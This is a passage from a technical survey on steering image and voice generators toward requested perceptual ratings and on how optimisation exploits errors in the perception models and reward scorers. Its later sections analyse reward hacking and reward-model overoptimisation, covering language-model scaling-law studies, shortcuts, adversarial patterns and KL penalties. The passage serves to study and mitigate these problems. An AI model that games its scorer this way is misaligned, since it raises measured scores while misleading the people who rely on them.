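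Feedback without conditioning showed the same pattern. It reached the requested values almost as precisely as the full method, but raised the auditor's score less than half as much on every trait. On soap, conditioning alone raised the auditor's score as much as the full method did, but its error according to R was not much better than the 0.24 of a method that always produces 0.5. On food, its error was no better than that method's. So most of the visible change came from conditioning, while feedback made the results precise. This is probably because conditioning acts from the first step, when the generator sets the layout. A complex room needs more objects, and late corrections to a nearly finished picture can't easily add them.

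Writing the requested rating into the prompt produced a larger error than ignoring the request would have, and the auditor's score barely changed. UG-flow changed the pictures, but not in a controlled way. When asked for similar levels of room complexity, it produced a washroom, a kitchen and a living room, whereas ScoreDial kept the same room and changed how much was in it.

The full method's lead is less certain on some traits than on others. On food, its 0.187 is only 0.063 above MPGD-flow's 0.124, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors with ten seeds per method, treating the seeds as independent.

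Even the full method probably moved the traits less than requested. Ridge regression shrinks predictions, so an auditor would predict less than the full difference between images that people rate 0.8 apart. A well-calibrated auditor would predict a difference of about R² × 0.8, which is at least 0.49 here because all four auditors had an R² of at least 0.61. The observed rises of 0.285 for tyres and 0.187 for food are well below that. This estimate is rough because the auditors' calibration on generated images is unknown, which is also why the researchers chose not to use them as a second measure of accuracy.

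### How people rated the images

For tyres and soap, 15 people per trait rated 40 of ScoreDial's images without seeing the requested values. Their mean ratings rose with the requested values, with an R² of 0.665 for tyres and 0.786 for soap. This is good evidence, independent of R and the auditor, that the method changes what people see.

It is weaker evidence that people see the requested value, because ScoreDial reports no slope and no error between the ratings and the requests. But R² does set a lower limit on the error. Whatever the slope, the root-mean-square difference between ratings and requests can't be smaller than

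SD(c) · √(1 − R²)

The five requested values have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the limit is 0.16 for tyres and 0.13 for soap. Part of this comes from noise in 15 people's ratings, but it is still roughly ten times the mean error that R gives for the same method. A user who needs a rating within 0.05 of the request therefore shouldn't rely on R's figure.

In a second test, people compared two rows of five images in which the requested rating rose from left to right. They chose the row where the tyres became more clearly slip-resistant or the soap more clearly translucent. They preferred ScoreDial's row in 84% to 98% of judgements, depending on the trait and the competing method. Against MPGD-flow, they preferred it in 95% of judgements for tyres and 97% for soap, which is consistent with the auditor's results. The test measures how visible the change is, but not whether each image matches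 its requested rating.

Nobody has tested the other two traits with people. That matters most for food, which depends most on personal taste and showed the smallest rise in the auditor's score. The auditor was trained on the same ratings as R, so the two may share mistakes. None of the four traits is an impression of a person, such as trustworthiness. Raters disagree a lot about trustworthiness, so it is unclear whether a few hundred ratings would be enough for it.

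### Blending between extremes

A third approach needs neither value-labelled pictures for training the generator nor a score during sampling. *CogBlender* rewrites the user's prompt into extreme versions, such as a very pleasant and very calm valley, and blends the generator's predictions for these prompts at every step. With valence v and arousal a between 0 and 1, the weights are:

| Extreme | Weight | For v = 0.8, a = 0.3 |
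|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and excited | v · a | 0.24 |
| Pleasant and calm | v · (1 − a) | 0.56 |
| Unpleasant and excited | (1 − v) · a | 0.06 |
| Unpleasant and calm | (1 − v) · (1 − a) | 0.14 |

The blend makes up 75% of the final prediction, and the original prompt supplies the rest. Giving the extremes full weight reduced the errors but made the pictures match the prompt less closely.

In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) use a similar idea to edit facial expressions. They place emotions such as "happy" and "sleepy" on a map of valence and arousal, find the three that surround the requested point, and blend the predictions for those three. They show that blending predictions works better than blending prompt embeddings. When they edited the colour of a flower, blending predictions gave smooth transitions, while blending embeddings gave large patches of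 one colour with sudden jumps.

Smooth transitions don't guarantee the right value, because people may not see a half-and-half blend as 0.5. Over a grid of requests from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, CogBlender's mean error according to predictors was 0.257 for valence and 0.299 for arousal. A method that always scored 0.5 would have an error of 0.30. FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, two general image generators that received the request as words such as "slightly happy", had slightly larger errors, from 0.28 to 0.32. On three face datasets with scales from −1 to 1, Mannering and colleagues' method had a root-mean-square error of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 for an earlier face editor. If these figures average over the two dimensions, a method that always produced a neutral face would have an error of about 0.64. Mannering and colleagues tested accuracy only with a predictor.

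Mannering and colleagues also found that in real videos of 48 actors, face-recognition similarity to the same actor's neutral face fell as expressions became stronger. A lower similarity score after a strong edit therefore does not prove that the edit changed who the face seems to be.

People's ratings give a better picture of these systems than the predictors do. Three studies had people rate valence and arousal and compared the answers with the requests:

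| System | Scale | Mean error: valence / arousal | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogBlender | 0 to 1 | 0.114 / 0.190 | Nano Banana 2: 0.123 / 0.237 |
| EmoFeedback² | 1 to 9 | 0.62 / 0.72 | Qwen-Image: 0.93 / 0.90 |
| MooD | −1 to 1 | 0.35 / 0.39 | EmoEdit: 0.42 / 0.37 |

The errors are about 11% and 19% of the scale's width for CogBlender, 8% and 9% for EmoFeedback², and 18% and 20% for MooD (assuming its researchers converted the nine-point ratings to the range of the requests). The studies used different requests and prompts, so results can be compared only within each study. A prompt works nearly as well as CogBlender for valence. For dominance, the viewer's sense of being in control, CogBlender's ratings correlated with the requests at 0.59 and Nano Banana 2's at only 0.15. Prompts seem to work best for qualities that ordinary language describes well.

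In Yin and colleagues' MooD study, predicted and human ratings also gave different results. MooD had a lower arousal error than EmoEdit, an earlier emotion editor, based on the predictor's ratings, but a slightly higher one based on ratings from 33 people.

These tests work because the raters didn't know the request. *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator with a reward equal to the negative distance from the requested valence and arousal. It reports that people scored its images 4.32 out of 5 for emotional expressiveness, compared with 3.67 for EmotiCrafter's. But these raters saw the target, with a description such as "very happy and excited", and judged how well the image fitted it. Their scores show that the images suit the label, but give little evidence of whether images requested at 2 look different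 from images requested at 3.

CogBlender's evidence on memorability comes only from MemNet, the predictor that GANalyze also used. The MemNet scores of CogBlender's images rose clearly with the requested memorability, while those of the two prompted generators hardly changed. GANalyze's scores also rose steeply, but its images looked worse. None of the methods produced images with very low memorability scores. Nobody tested how well viewers remembered CogBlender's images, so the evidence that they are more memorable is weaker than GANalyze's, which includes a recognition test.

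### Voices

Speech synthesis has the same problem, and so far its methods rely on conditioning. *Voice Impression Control in Zero-Shot TTS* (Fujita, Horiguchi and Ijima, 2025) presents a system that copies a speaker's voice from a short recording and changes the impression it gives. The system describes a voice with 11 scores from 1 to 7, one for each pair of traits, such as dark–bright or masculine–feminine. Listeners rated one utterance from each of 1,154 speakers on ten of the pairs, and the researchers calculated the eleventh, slow–fast, from the speaking rate. A model fitted to the ratings then labelled the rest of the roughly 1.6 million training utterances.

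Listeners compared changed voices with unchanged ones on a seven-point scale. For both speakers and all four impressions tested, larger requested changes produced larger perceived differences. The changes also made the voices sound less natural. For one speaker, naturalness fell from 3.72 out of 5 to 3.02 when the researchers made the voice 3 points darker and to 2.71 when they made it 3 points brighter.

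*LibriTTS-VI* (Ohmura, Ito and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the system on public data and measured how strongly it responds to requested ratings. The researchers raised one requested rating at a time from 1 to 7 and recorded the predicted impression. With perfect control, the prediction would rise by one point for each point requested, a slope of 1. The original design had an average slope of 0.12, so raising the request by 6 points raised the prediction by about 0.7 points. Qwen3-TTS, a speech model that takes written descriptions, had an average slope of 0.07.

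One cause is that the generator can ignore the number. In training, the same recording supplied both the speaker's identity and the impression values, so the generator could pick up a bright voice from the recording itself. Ohmura and colleagues raised the average slope to 0.16 by taking the identity from a different recording of the same speaker, and to 0.20 by removing the recording altogether, though the generator could then no longer copy a particular speaker. The same risk applies to any conditioned generator that has a second source of information about the trait, such as a reference photograph.

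Four trained listeners then rated the voices, and control varied greatly between impressions, which an average over all 11 doesn't show. If a voice doesn't change after a request for a 3-point shift, the squared error is about 9. For one speaker, the squared errors for darker and brighter voices were between 6.9 and 9.4, which means little or no control. For masculine–feminine they were between 0.4 and 0.8, a typical error of less than one point on the scale.

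Suda, Takamichi and Fukayama (2025), in *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora*, found an even weaker response for likability. Requests from −2 to 2 moved the predicted rating only from −0.51 to −0.23, a slope of 0.07. They suggest that keeping the speaker's identity limits how much likability can change. Leakage may also contribute, because they took the speaker information and the likability label from the same utterance. In a listening test with 100 people, likability rose with the request for three of the four speakers and fell for the fourth, perhaps because that voice sounded unnatural after conversion.

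Suda and colleagues' labels also had a calibration problem that is easy to repeat. Their predictor's outputs correlated at only 0.46 with listeners' ratings and bunched near the middle of the scale. They stretched the predictions until they were as spread out as the human ratings. This left the correlation unchanged, but it made the predictions overstate how far ratings were from the mean. If the relation is linear, a voice with a stretched prediction 0.5 above the mean will on average get a human rating only 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 above the mean. Even if a generator reproduced these labels perfectly, its voices would on average be rated only about half as far from the mean as requested. Stretching does no harm when users only want a "more likeable" voice, but unstretched predictions are better labels when users request a specific rating.

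### Calibrating the control

A control that responds weakly but steadily can still be useful, because its users can correct for the weakness. The procedure is the same for conditioning, feedback and blending:

1. Generate about ten images at each of five requested values.
2. Have people who don't know the requests rate them.
3. Fit a line or a smooth rising curve from request to mean rating.
4. To get a rating h, request the value at which the curve reaches h.

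Suppose the fitted line is H = 0.35 + 0.3c. To get a mean rating of 0.6, the user should request (0.6 − 0.35) / 0.3 = 0.83. A mean rating of 0.7 would need a request of 1.17, which is outside the scale, so this generator can't reach it.

Calibration corrects the average rating but doesn't reduce the variation between images. If images made with the same request differ by 0.15 in their ratings, they will still differ by about that much after calibration. The remedy is to generate several and have people choose among them. The calibration curve also holds only for the generator, settings and kind of rater used to produce it.

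## How optimisation exploits the perception model's errors

Stronger steering can change the perception model's errors, and a calibration curve does not correct for that. Four causes account for most exploitation: random prediction error, extrapolation beyond the rated items, adversarial patterns that change the score but not what viewers perceive, and shortcuts, where the model scores something that happened to occur with the trait. Random error only makes part of the steering ineffective. Any of the other three can leave people's ratings unchanged or lower them while the predicted rating rises.

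### Random prediction error

Random error in the perception model reduces the gain from search. Suppose predicted and human ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.775 (R² = 0.6). By the best-of-N rule given earlier, picking the best of 100 candidates then raises the human rating by 0.775 × 2.51 = 1.94 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 if the predictions were perfect. The gain is smaller because the model tends to overrate the candidate it ranks highest.

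Searching more candidates still increases the gain in human ratings, from 2.51 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates to 2.98 with 10,000. The shortfall also grows, but it never exceeds the gain.

The predicted rating can overstate the result in points, depending on how the model was fitted. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the prediction equals the human rating plus independent noise, the candidate with the highest prediction out of 100 has a predicted gain of 32 points but a gain of 19 in human ratings. A well-fitted ridge regression would also predict 19, because it has already shrunk its predictions by about the right amount.

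When the perception model's errors are random, steered outputs look normal and people rate them higher than unsteered ones, but by less than the best candidate's rank among the predictions would suggest.

### Extrapolation beyond the rated items

A perception model extends the trends it learned beyond the range of the rated items. If wider smiles went with higher trustworthiness ratings across ordinary faces, the model may give its highest prediction to a face with a mouth so wide that viewers find it disturbing. Outputs that exploit this error are usually exaggerated, and a predicted rating above that of any item in the training set is a good warning sign.

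The unfamiliar region can also be small and easy to miss. In this example, the correlation is still 0.775, but 1 output in 1,000 has a flaw, such as a smeared patch that resembles smooth skin in the model's features. The flaw raises the predicted rating by 5 standard deviations and lowers the human rating by 2. The table shows average gains in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains the flaw | Predicted gain | Human gain | Human gain if the flaw did not exist |
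|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.5 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 6.5 | −0.8 | 3.0 |

When a pool of 1,000 outputs includes any with the flaw, one of them ranks first about 97% of the time. The average of −0.1 therefore combines the roughly 39% of searches that return an excellent output with the other 61%, which return one that people rate well below average. Looking at 20 finished outputs would reveal this split much sooner than tracking the mean.

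Cross-validation would probably not reveal the flaw, which lowers the correlation across all outputs only from 0.775 to about 0.75. A random set of 1,004 faces has a 37% chance of containing no flawed face, and Peterson and colleagues removed distorted faces by hand before anyone rated them.

### Adversarial patterns

A perception model that takes pixels as input adds up many small influences. A 512-pixel-square colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by one level out of 255 changes the predicted rating by 0.0001 points, up for some numbers and down for others. Shifting every number by one level in its favourable direction would then raise the prediction by about 79 points, and nobody could see the difference. Real networks aren't linear, so the actual gain would differ, but image networks are known to be sensitive to small, well-chosen changes.

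Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, explain why guidance with ready-made networks is especially prone to this problem. "Training-free" means that the network learned from clean pictures and the method applies it to the clean estimate, as Universal Guidance does. Their argument concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. Training on noisy images in effect averages the network's loss over the noise. If the loss never exceeds C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the slope of the averaged loss cannot exceed

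C · √(2/π) / σ

With C = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit on the gradient is 1.6. A network trained only on clean pictures has no such limit, so its gradient can be very steep even where a person would notice no change.

To make the gradients visible, Shen and colleagues started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards a class such as "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images produced an image resembling the target, while the ready-made classifier produced an unrecognisable pattern. When they averaged the ready-made classifier's gradient over ten random transformations of the image, the target's colours and shape began to emerge. In another test, they guided a diffusion model towards "indigo bird" and found that the classifier's loss could be low even when the guidance had failed.

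This evidence is mostly visual, and exploitation does not explain every failure of guidance. Sometimes the method has too few steps to reach the goal, and the loss stays high. With exploitation, the loss is low even though guidance has failed.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a generator's weights using the variant of DRaFT that averages gradients over noisy copies of the finished picture. With the original scorer, the HPSv2.1 score rose while other scores and visual quality fell. All the scores improved when the gradients came from a flattened version of the same scorer. Steep spots in the scorer were probably part of the problem, though flattening may also have helped by making the optimisation gentler.

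A large change in predicted rating with little or no visible change, or with only a faint texture, suggests that the optimisation is exploiting the perception model's errors. The score may also drop when someone crops or resizes the picture slightly. In *ScoreDial*'s tyre test, MPGD-flow almost exactly reached the requested predictions without changing the auditor's score. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove that exploitation was the cause.

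### Shortcuts

A perception model's shortcut can mislead steering even when the outputs are ordinary. If the faces that people rated as trustworthy were also in softer light, the model may learn to use the light. Steering could then soften the light without changing the expression. Researchers could test whether the light is a shortcut by softening it in some unsteered faces and asking people whether those faces look more trustworthy. If they do, the light is part of the impression, and the model's use of it is not a shortcut.

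The standard example in text is a scorer that favours length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a scorer can learn to reward length itself, and a model trained on its scores then writes longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the original during training, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

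Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, observed two likely shortcuts in pictures. They built a scorer, DiNa-LRM, on the internal features of a diffusion model and fitted it to about 800,000 human comparisons. They then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium by reinforcement learning, with PickScore as an auditor. Early in training both scores rose. Later PickScore stalled or even fell, and two habits appeared:

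- The generator put people into scenes whose prompts mentioned none. The researchers had noticed that the scorer tended to favour images with people in them.
- Pictures drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic style.

Any one of these pictures might look good on its own, and neither habit is a distortion. The sign of a shortcut is that the same unrequested feature appears across unrelated prompts, so you need to look at a grid of outputs to see it.

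### The rise and fall measured on language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this exploitation in text. Collecting enough human ratings to track quality throughout optimisation would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised answers against the smaller scorers while tracking the large scorer's ratings.

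They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones. The large scorer's rating followed these curves:

- Best of N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. For best of N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so 100 candidates give a divergence of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at N = 10, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, and falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its prediction at N = 60,000.

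Larger scorers and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the scorer more. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the large scorer's rating as stopping early.

They also proved that independent random error of the kind in the first worked example can never make the true rating fall as the predicted one rises. They did observe a fall, so something else must have contributed, and they mainly suspected extrapolation.

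*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later tested these ideas on methods that train a language model directly on human choices, with no separate scorer. GPT-4 judged the answers. The reinforcement learning curve still fitted the results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

The more recent test asks how far the available ratings allow optimisation to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter scorer in place of people and fitted scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

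√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The formula fitted with an R² of 97% to 99%, both for best of N and for a method that reweights ordinary outputs by their scores. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit on the gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

The formula also gives a rough rule for how hard to search. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Because their theory assumes that the true scores of different outputs are independent and normally distributed, it describes where gains stop but not how much damage a rare flaw does beyond that point.

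### Preference and consistency scores in image models

Image generators show the same conflict between scores. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, on one type of score at a time. HPSv2 estimated human preference, while an object detector and a fine-tuned vision-language model each checked whether the picture matched its prompt.

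Training on one score mostly improved scores of the same type and lowered others. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects, and the run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the two consistency scores produced simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and preference scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made progress steadier, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

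All four kinds of training also produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged into a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the scorers could not detect these errors. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts, and counted how often each scorer scored the clean one higher, with a tie counting as half.

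| Scorer | Share of pairs in which it preferred the clean picture |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 56% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone could move a figure by about seven points either way. HPSv2 therefore does no better than chance, and the LAION predictor appears to score the damaged picture higher slightly more often than not. Combining HPSv2 with the detector failed because averaging two scores doesn't help detect an error that both scorers miss.

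The researchers added ArtifactReward themselves. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the 80% figure is somewhat too high.

GPT-4o then rated the realism of the trained generators' pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. The second figure in each cell is for training that also included ArtifactReward.

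| Training score | Realism, 1-billion-parameter model | Realism, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.63 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.65 |

Training with HPSv2 alone made the larger model's images less realistic than before. On the smaller model, every kind of training raised realism, presumably because that model had much more room to improve. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, but it lowered the aesthetic score when combined with HPSv2. All of these scores come from a model, so they show that another scorer can detect the damage but not how much people mind it.

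Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, connect exploitation to the scorer's accuracy. CLIP matched human choices between high-quality pictures 60% of the time, HPSv2 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, while the HPS score had fallen by 2.8% and the HP score by 4.4%. Whether another scorer can reveal exploitation thus depends on what it measures. ICT also responds to agreement with the prompt, so anyone who had checked the results with ICT alone would have seen no problem.

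The same study argues that exploitation occurs partly because the highest achievable score varies between prompts. The researchers scored 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed greatly, yet most training methods set one target for all prompts. Their example is a loss of the form C − R, where C is a constant, but it doesn't support the argument because changing C leaves the gradient unchanged. The argument does apply when a method must reach a requested value. If a scowling face can look at most 0.6 trustworthy without ceasing to scowl, a method that must bring R to 0.8 can succeed only by changing the expression or by finding an error in R.

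### The most optimised model lost on quality

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge this. They trained FLUX.1-dev to write legible text in pictures, such as a slogan on a billboard, using scores from a text-recognition program. They compared the original generator with versions from two stages of Flow-GRPO reinforcement learning and a version trained with their own method, GDRO, which learns from pictures generated and scored in advance.

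Twenty-one people chose a winner from each of 20 sets of four pictures on text accuracy, agreement with the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie among the three trained versions.

| Version | Text-recognition score | Wins on text accuracy | Wins on prompt agreement | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
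| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The first part of training was useful, since people almost never chose the original generator for its text. Further training that raised the score from 0.87 to 0.95 was not useful. People saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained versions in 83% of judgements, and they chose the later Flow-GRPO model for quality only 8% of the time, far less often than the original generator.

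The pictures suggest that Flow-GRPO raised the score by exploiting the recognition program's errors. The program was poor at reading slanted lettering that people could read easily, and gave one such picture only 0.50. Flow-GRPO made the text large, upright and facing the viewer, which raised the score to 1.0 but crowded out the rest of the scene. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all its geographical detail.

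Wang and colleagues chose the comparison and were testing their own method, and 420 votes on 20 sets of pictures are less informative than 420 independent votes. Even so, the gap between 33% and 8% is large. Models with the same predicted score can also differ considerably in how much their pictures have been damaged. Of the two models that scored 0.87, people preferred GDRO's pictures on quality almost twice as often.

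UnifiedReward, an automatic auditor, detected some of this. Its ratings for coherence and style fell as Flow-GRPO's text score rose to 0.95. In a second task, where prompts only listed objects and their colours or positions, its rating for prompt agreement kept rising while the pictures became almost flat drawings. Losing detail did not lower this rating because the prompts had not required any.

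### Whether gradients or search exploit more

There is a good argument that gradient-based optimisation exploits the scorer's errors more than random search does. In the pixel example, one gradient step raises the score by 79 points, while the best of 1,000 random changes of the same size raises it by only about 0.3, so random search is very unlikely to find adversarial patterns. An earlier study of reinforcement learning for diffusion models, cited by Hong and colleagues, hypothesised for a similar reason that methods with direct access to the scorer's gradient exploit the scorer more.

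The other causes need no gradient. Hong's and Wang's teams both found severe exploitation with reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores. *Exploring the Lands Between* (Mecke, Buschek and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case for search because people rated the results. The team ran CMA-ES on StyleGAN2's latent vector, starting from one person's face and searching for a face that a recognition model would accept as someone else. Across the whole study, 100 people rated 1,120 pairs of faces, and each pair was rated ten times.

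| Face compared with the original | Recognition model's distance (lower means more alike) | Model accepts as same person | People who say same person | Distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random change | 0.29 | 99% | 84% | 19 |
| Closest match found by search | 0.31 | 99% | 31% | 280 |
| Looser match found by search | 0.53 | 80% | 11% | 217 |
| Unrelated face | 0.80 | 2% | 2% | 136 |

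The recognition model gave nearly the same score to small random changes and to the closest matches from the search, but people accepted 84% of the random changes and only 31% of the search's matches. The search partly worked, since people accepted just 2% of unrelated faces. But most of its apparent success came from exploiting the model's errors, even though it used no derivatives. Many of the worst disagreements between the model and people were over images of children, which suggests that the model distinguishes children poorly.

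The result also shows that an audit can depend heavily on which model is used. Two other recognition models, which had played no part in the search, accepted 68% and 70% of the closest matches, but a third accepted only 22%. Anyone using just one of the first two as the auditor would have concluded that the search had largely worked.

These faces suggest another answer: what matters is how far the output lies from typical ones, whichever method produced it. The closest matches were about twice as far from the original as an unrelated face was. If their directions in latent space were roughly perpendicular to the original's, they lay about 2.7 times as far from the centre as a normal face does. Best of N cannot produce outputs that far out, because every candidate is an ordinary draw. CMA-ES and gradient steering without a penalty can. In the molecule test described earlier, the gradient method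 produced more unstable molecules than search did.

Measurements on language models partly support this answer. Aouad and colleagues' formula holds for two optimisers once K is known, but both reweight outputs that the original model already produces. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best of N for the same gain and for the same decline. A generator can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the score, and a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

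Distance in latent space or noise space has its own problems. *MIRA* proves that two nearby noise vectors need not lead to similar distributions of images, so keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't guarantee an ordinary picture. A small pixel distance doesn't rule out an adversarial pattern either, because such patterns change pixel values only slightly. Among the faces that Mecke and colleagues found by search, those farther from the original in latent space were more likely to pass as the same person (a correlation of 0.35), probably because the search had run longer and made real progress.

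Distance from typical outputs therefore seems to explain more than the choice between gradients and search, but it is only a rough guide because none of the usual distance measures captures the differences that matter to people. The choice of optimiser still affects how far the output moves and whether it can find adversarial patterns on the way. The predicted rating is a better basis than distance for comparing two methods. Gao and colleagues found that best of N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the large scorer's rating against the predicted rating instead of distance, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two ratings and eventually reached a higher peak in the large scorer's rating.

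## Making exploitation harder

More ratings reduce random prediction error, but they do little about extrapolation, adversarial patterns or shortcuts unless the ratings cover the kind of output that steering produces. Limits that keep outputs typical mainly address extrapolation. Robust perception models address adversarial patterns, and a second scorer can reveal a shortcut that the first one uses. New ratings of steered outputs can help with all three problems, but collecting them takes time and money.

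### Keeping outputs typical

The usual limit is the KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the generator's outputs move away from those of the original model. Some of the best evidence for it comes from *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium with and without the penalty. One task used GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Another used a text-recognition score. DeQA, which scores image quality, and ImageReward were not used in training.

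| Training | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

With the penalty, the generator reached almost the same task scores and kept nearly all of its original quality. Training took longer, and exploitation still occurred on some prompts. In a third task, which used PickScore, training without the penalty preserved quality, but different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures.

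Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about the KL penalty in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. The penalty slowed the rise in score, but at similar scores, pictures from runs with and without it showed similar exploitation. This suggests that a KL penalty mostly delays exploitation.

Liang and colleagues judged this by eye and give no figures, whereas the *Flow-GRPO* comparison has measurements at matched scores. But GenEval scores are a poor way to match two runs near the maximum of 1, because a run without the penalty can reach 0.95 and keep drifting while its score barely changes. Both findings may therefore be right. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, which also favours the delay account.

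The earlier example of a rare flaw shows why to expect a delay. One output in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 5 standard deviations to the predicted rating and takes 2 off the human rating. Steering with a KL penalty of strength α multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(R/α), so it multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(5/α). The table gives α and the average gains in standard deviations.

| α | Outputs with the flaw | Predicted gain | Human gain |
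|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6.8 | −0.4 |

A strong penalty keeps the flaw rare but also limits the gain from good outputs, because it treats equally probable outputs alike whether or not the perception model misjudges them.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the KL penalty more selective. For each picture, the method computes the share of the rest of the batch that it outscores on the main scorer, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other scorers. A picture that outscores 95% on the main scorer but an average of 45% on the others gets 0.50. The penalty applies only to the pictures with the largest differences, and penalising about 10% of pictures was enough to prevent exploitation in the team's tests. The method's weak point is its choice of other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The LAION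 predictor did poorly at spotting damaged pictures in Hong and colleagues' test, so it would often miss structural damage.

The KL penalty can also be computed in the other direction. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists a method that penalises KL(data ‖ generator), measured against real images. This divergence grows when the generator stops producing something found in the data, so penalising it protects variety.

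These penalties apply when training changes the generator's weights. In noise optimisation, the obvious thing to limit is the noise, and Tang and colleagues' Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) already penalises noise that doesn't look random. *MIRA* shows how this penalty can fail. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic predictor as the score, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. With darkness as the score, its pictures turned almost black, and a white cat named in the prompt disappeared.

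*MIRA* penalises changes in the image distribution instead. The exact KL divergence is too hard to compute, so the method uses

β(S₀ − S), with S = Σₜ σₜ² ‖s(xₜ)‖²

Here s(xₜ) is the generator's estimate of the direction that makes the noisy image more probable, σₜ² is the noise variance at step t, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. On a measure of distance from 900 ordinary pictures, DNO's outputs scored 0.281 and *MIRA*'s scored 0.063. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred *MIRA*'s picture to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the figure was only 56% in a separate study on SDXL.

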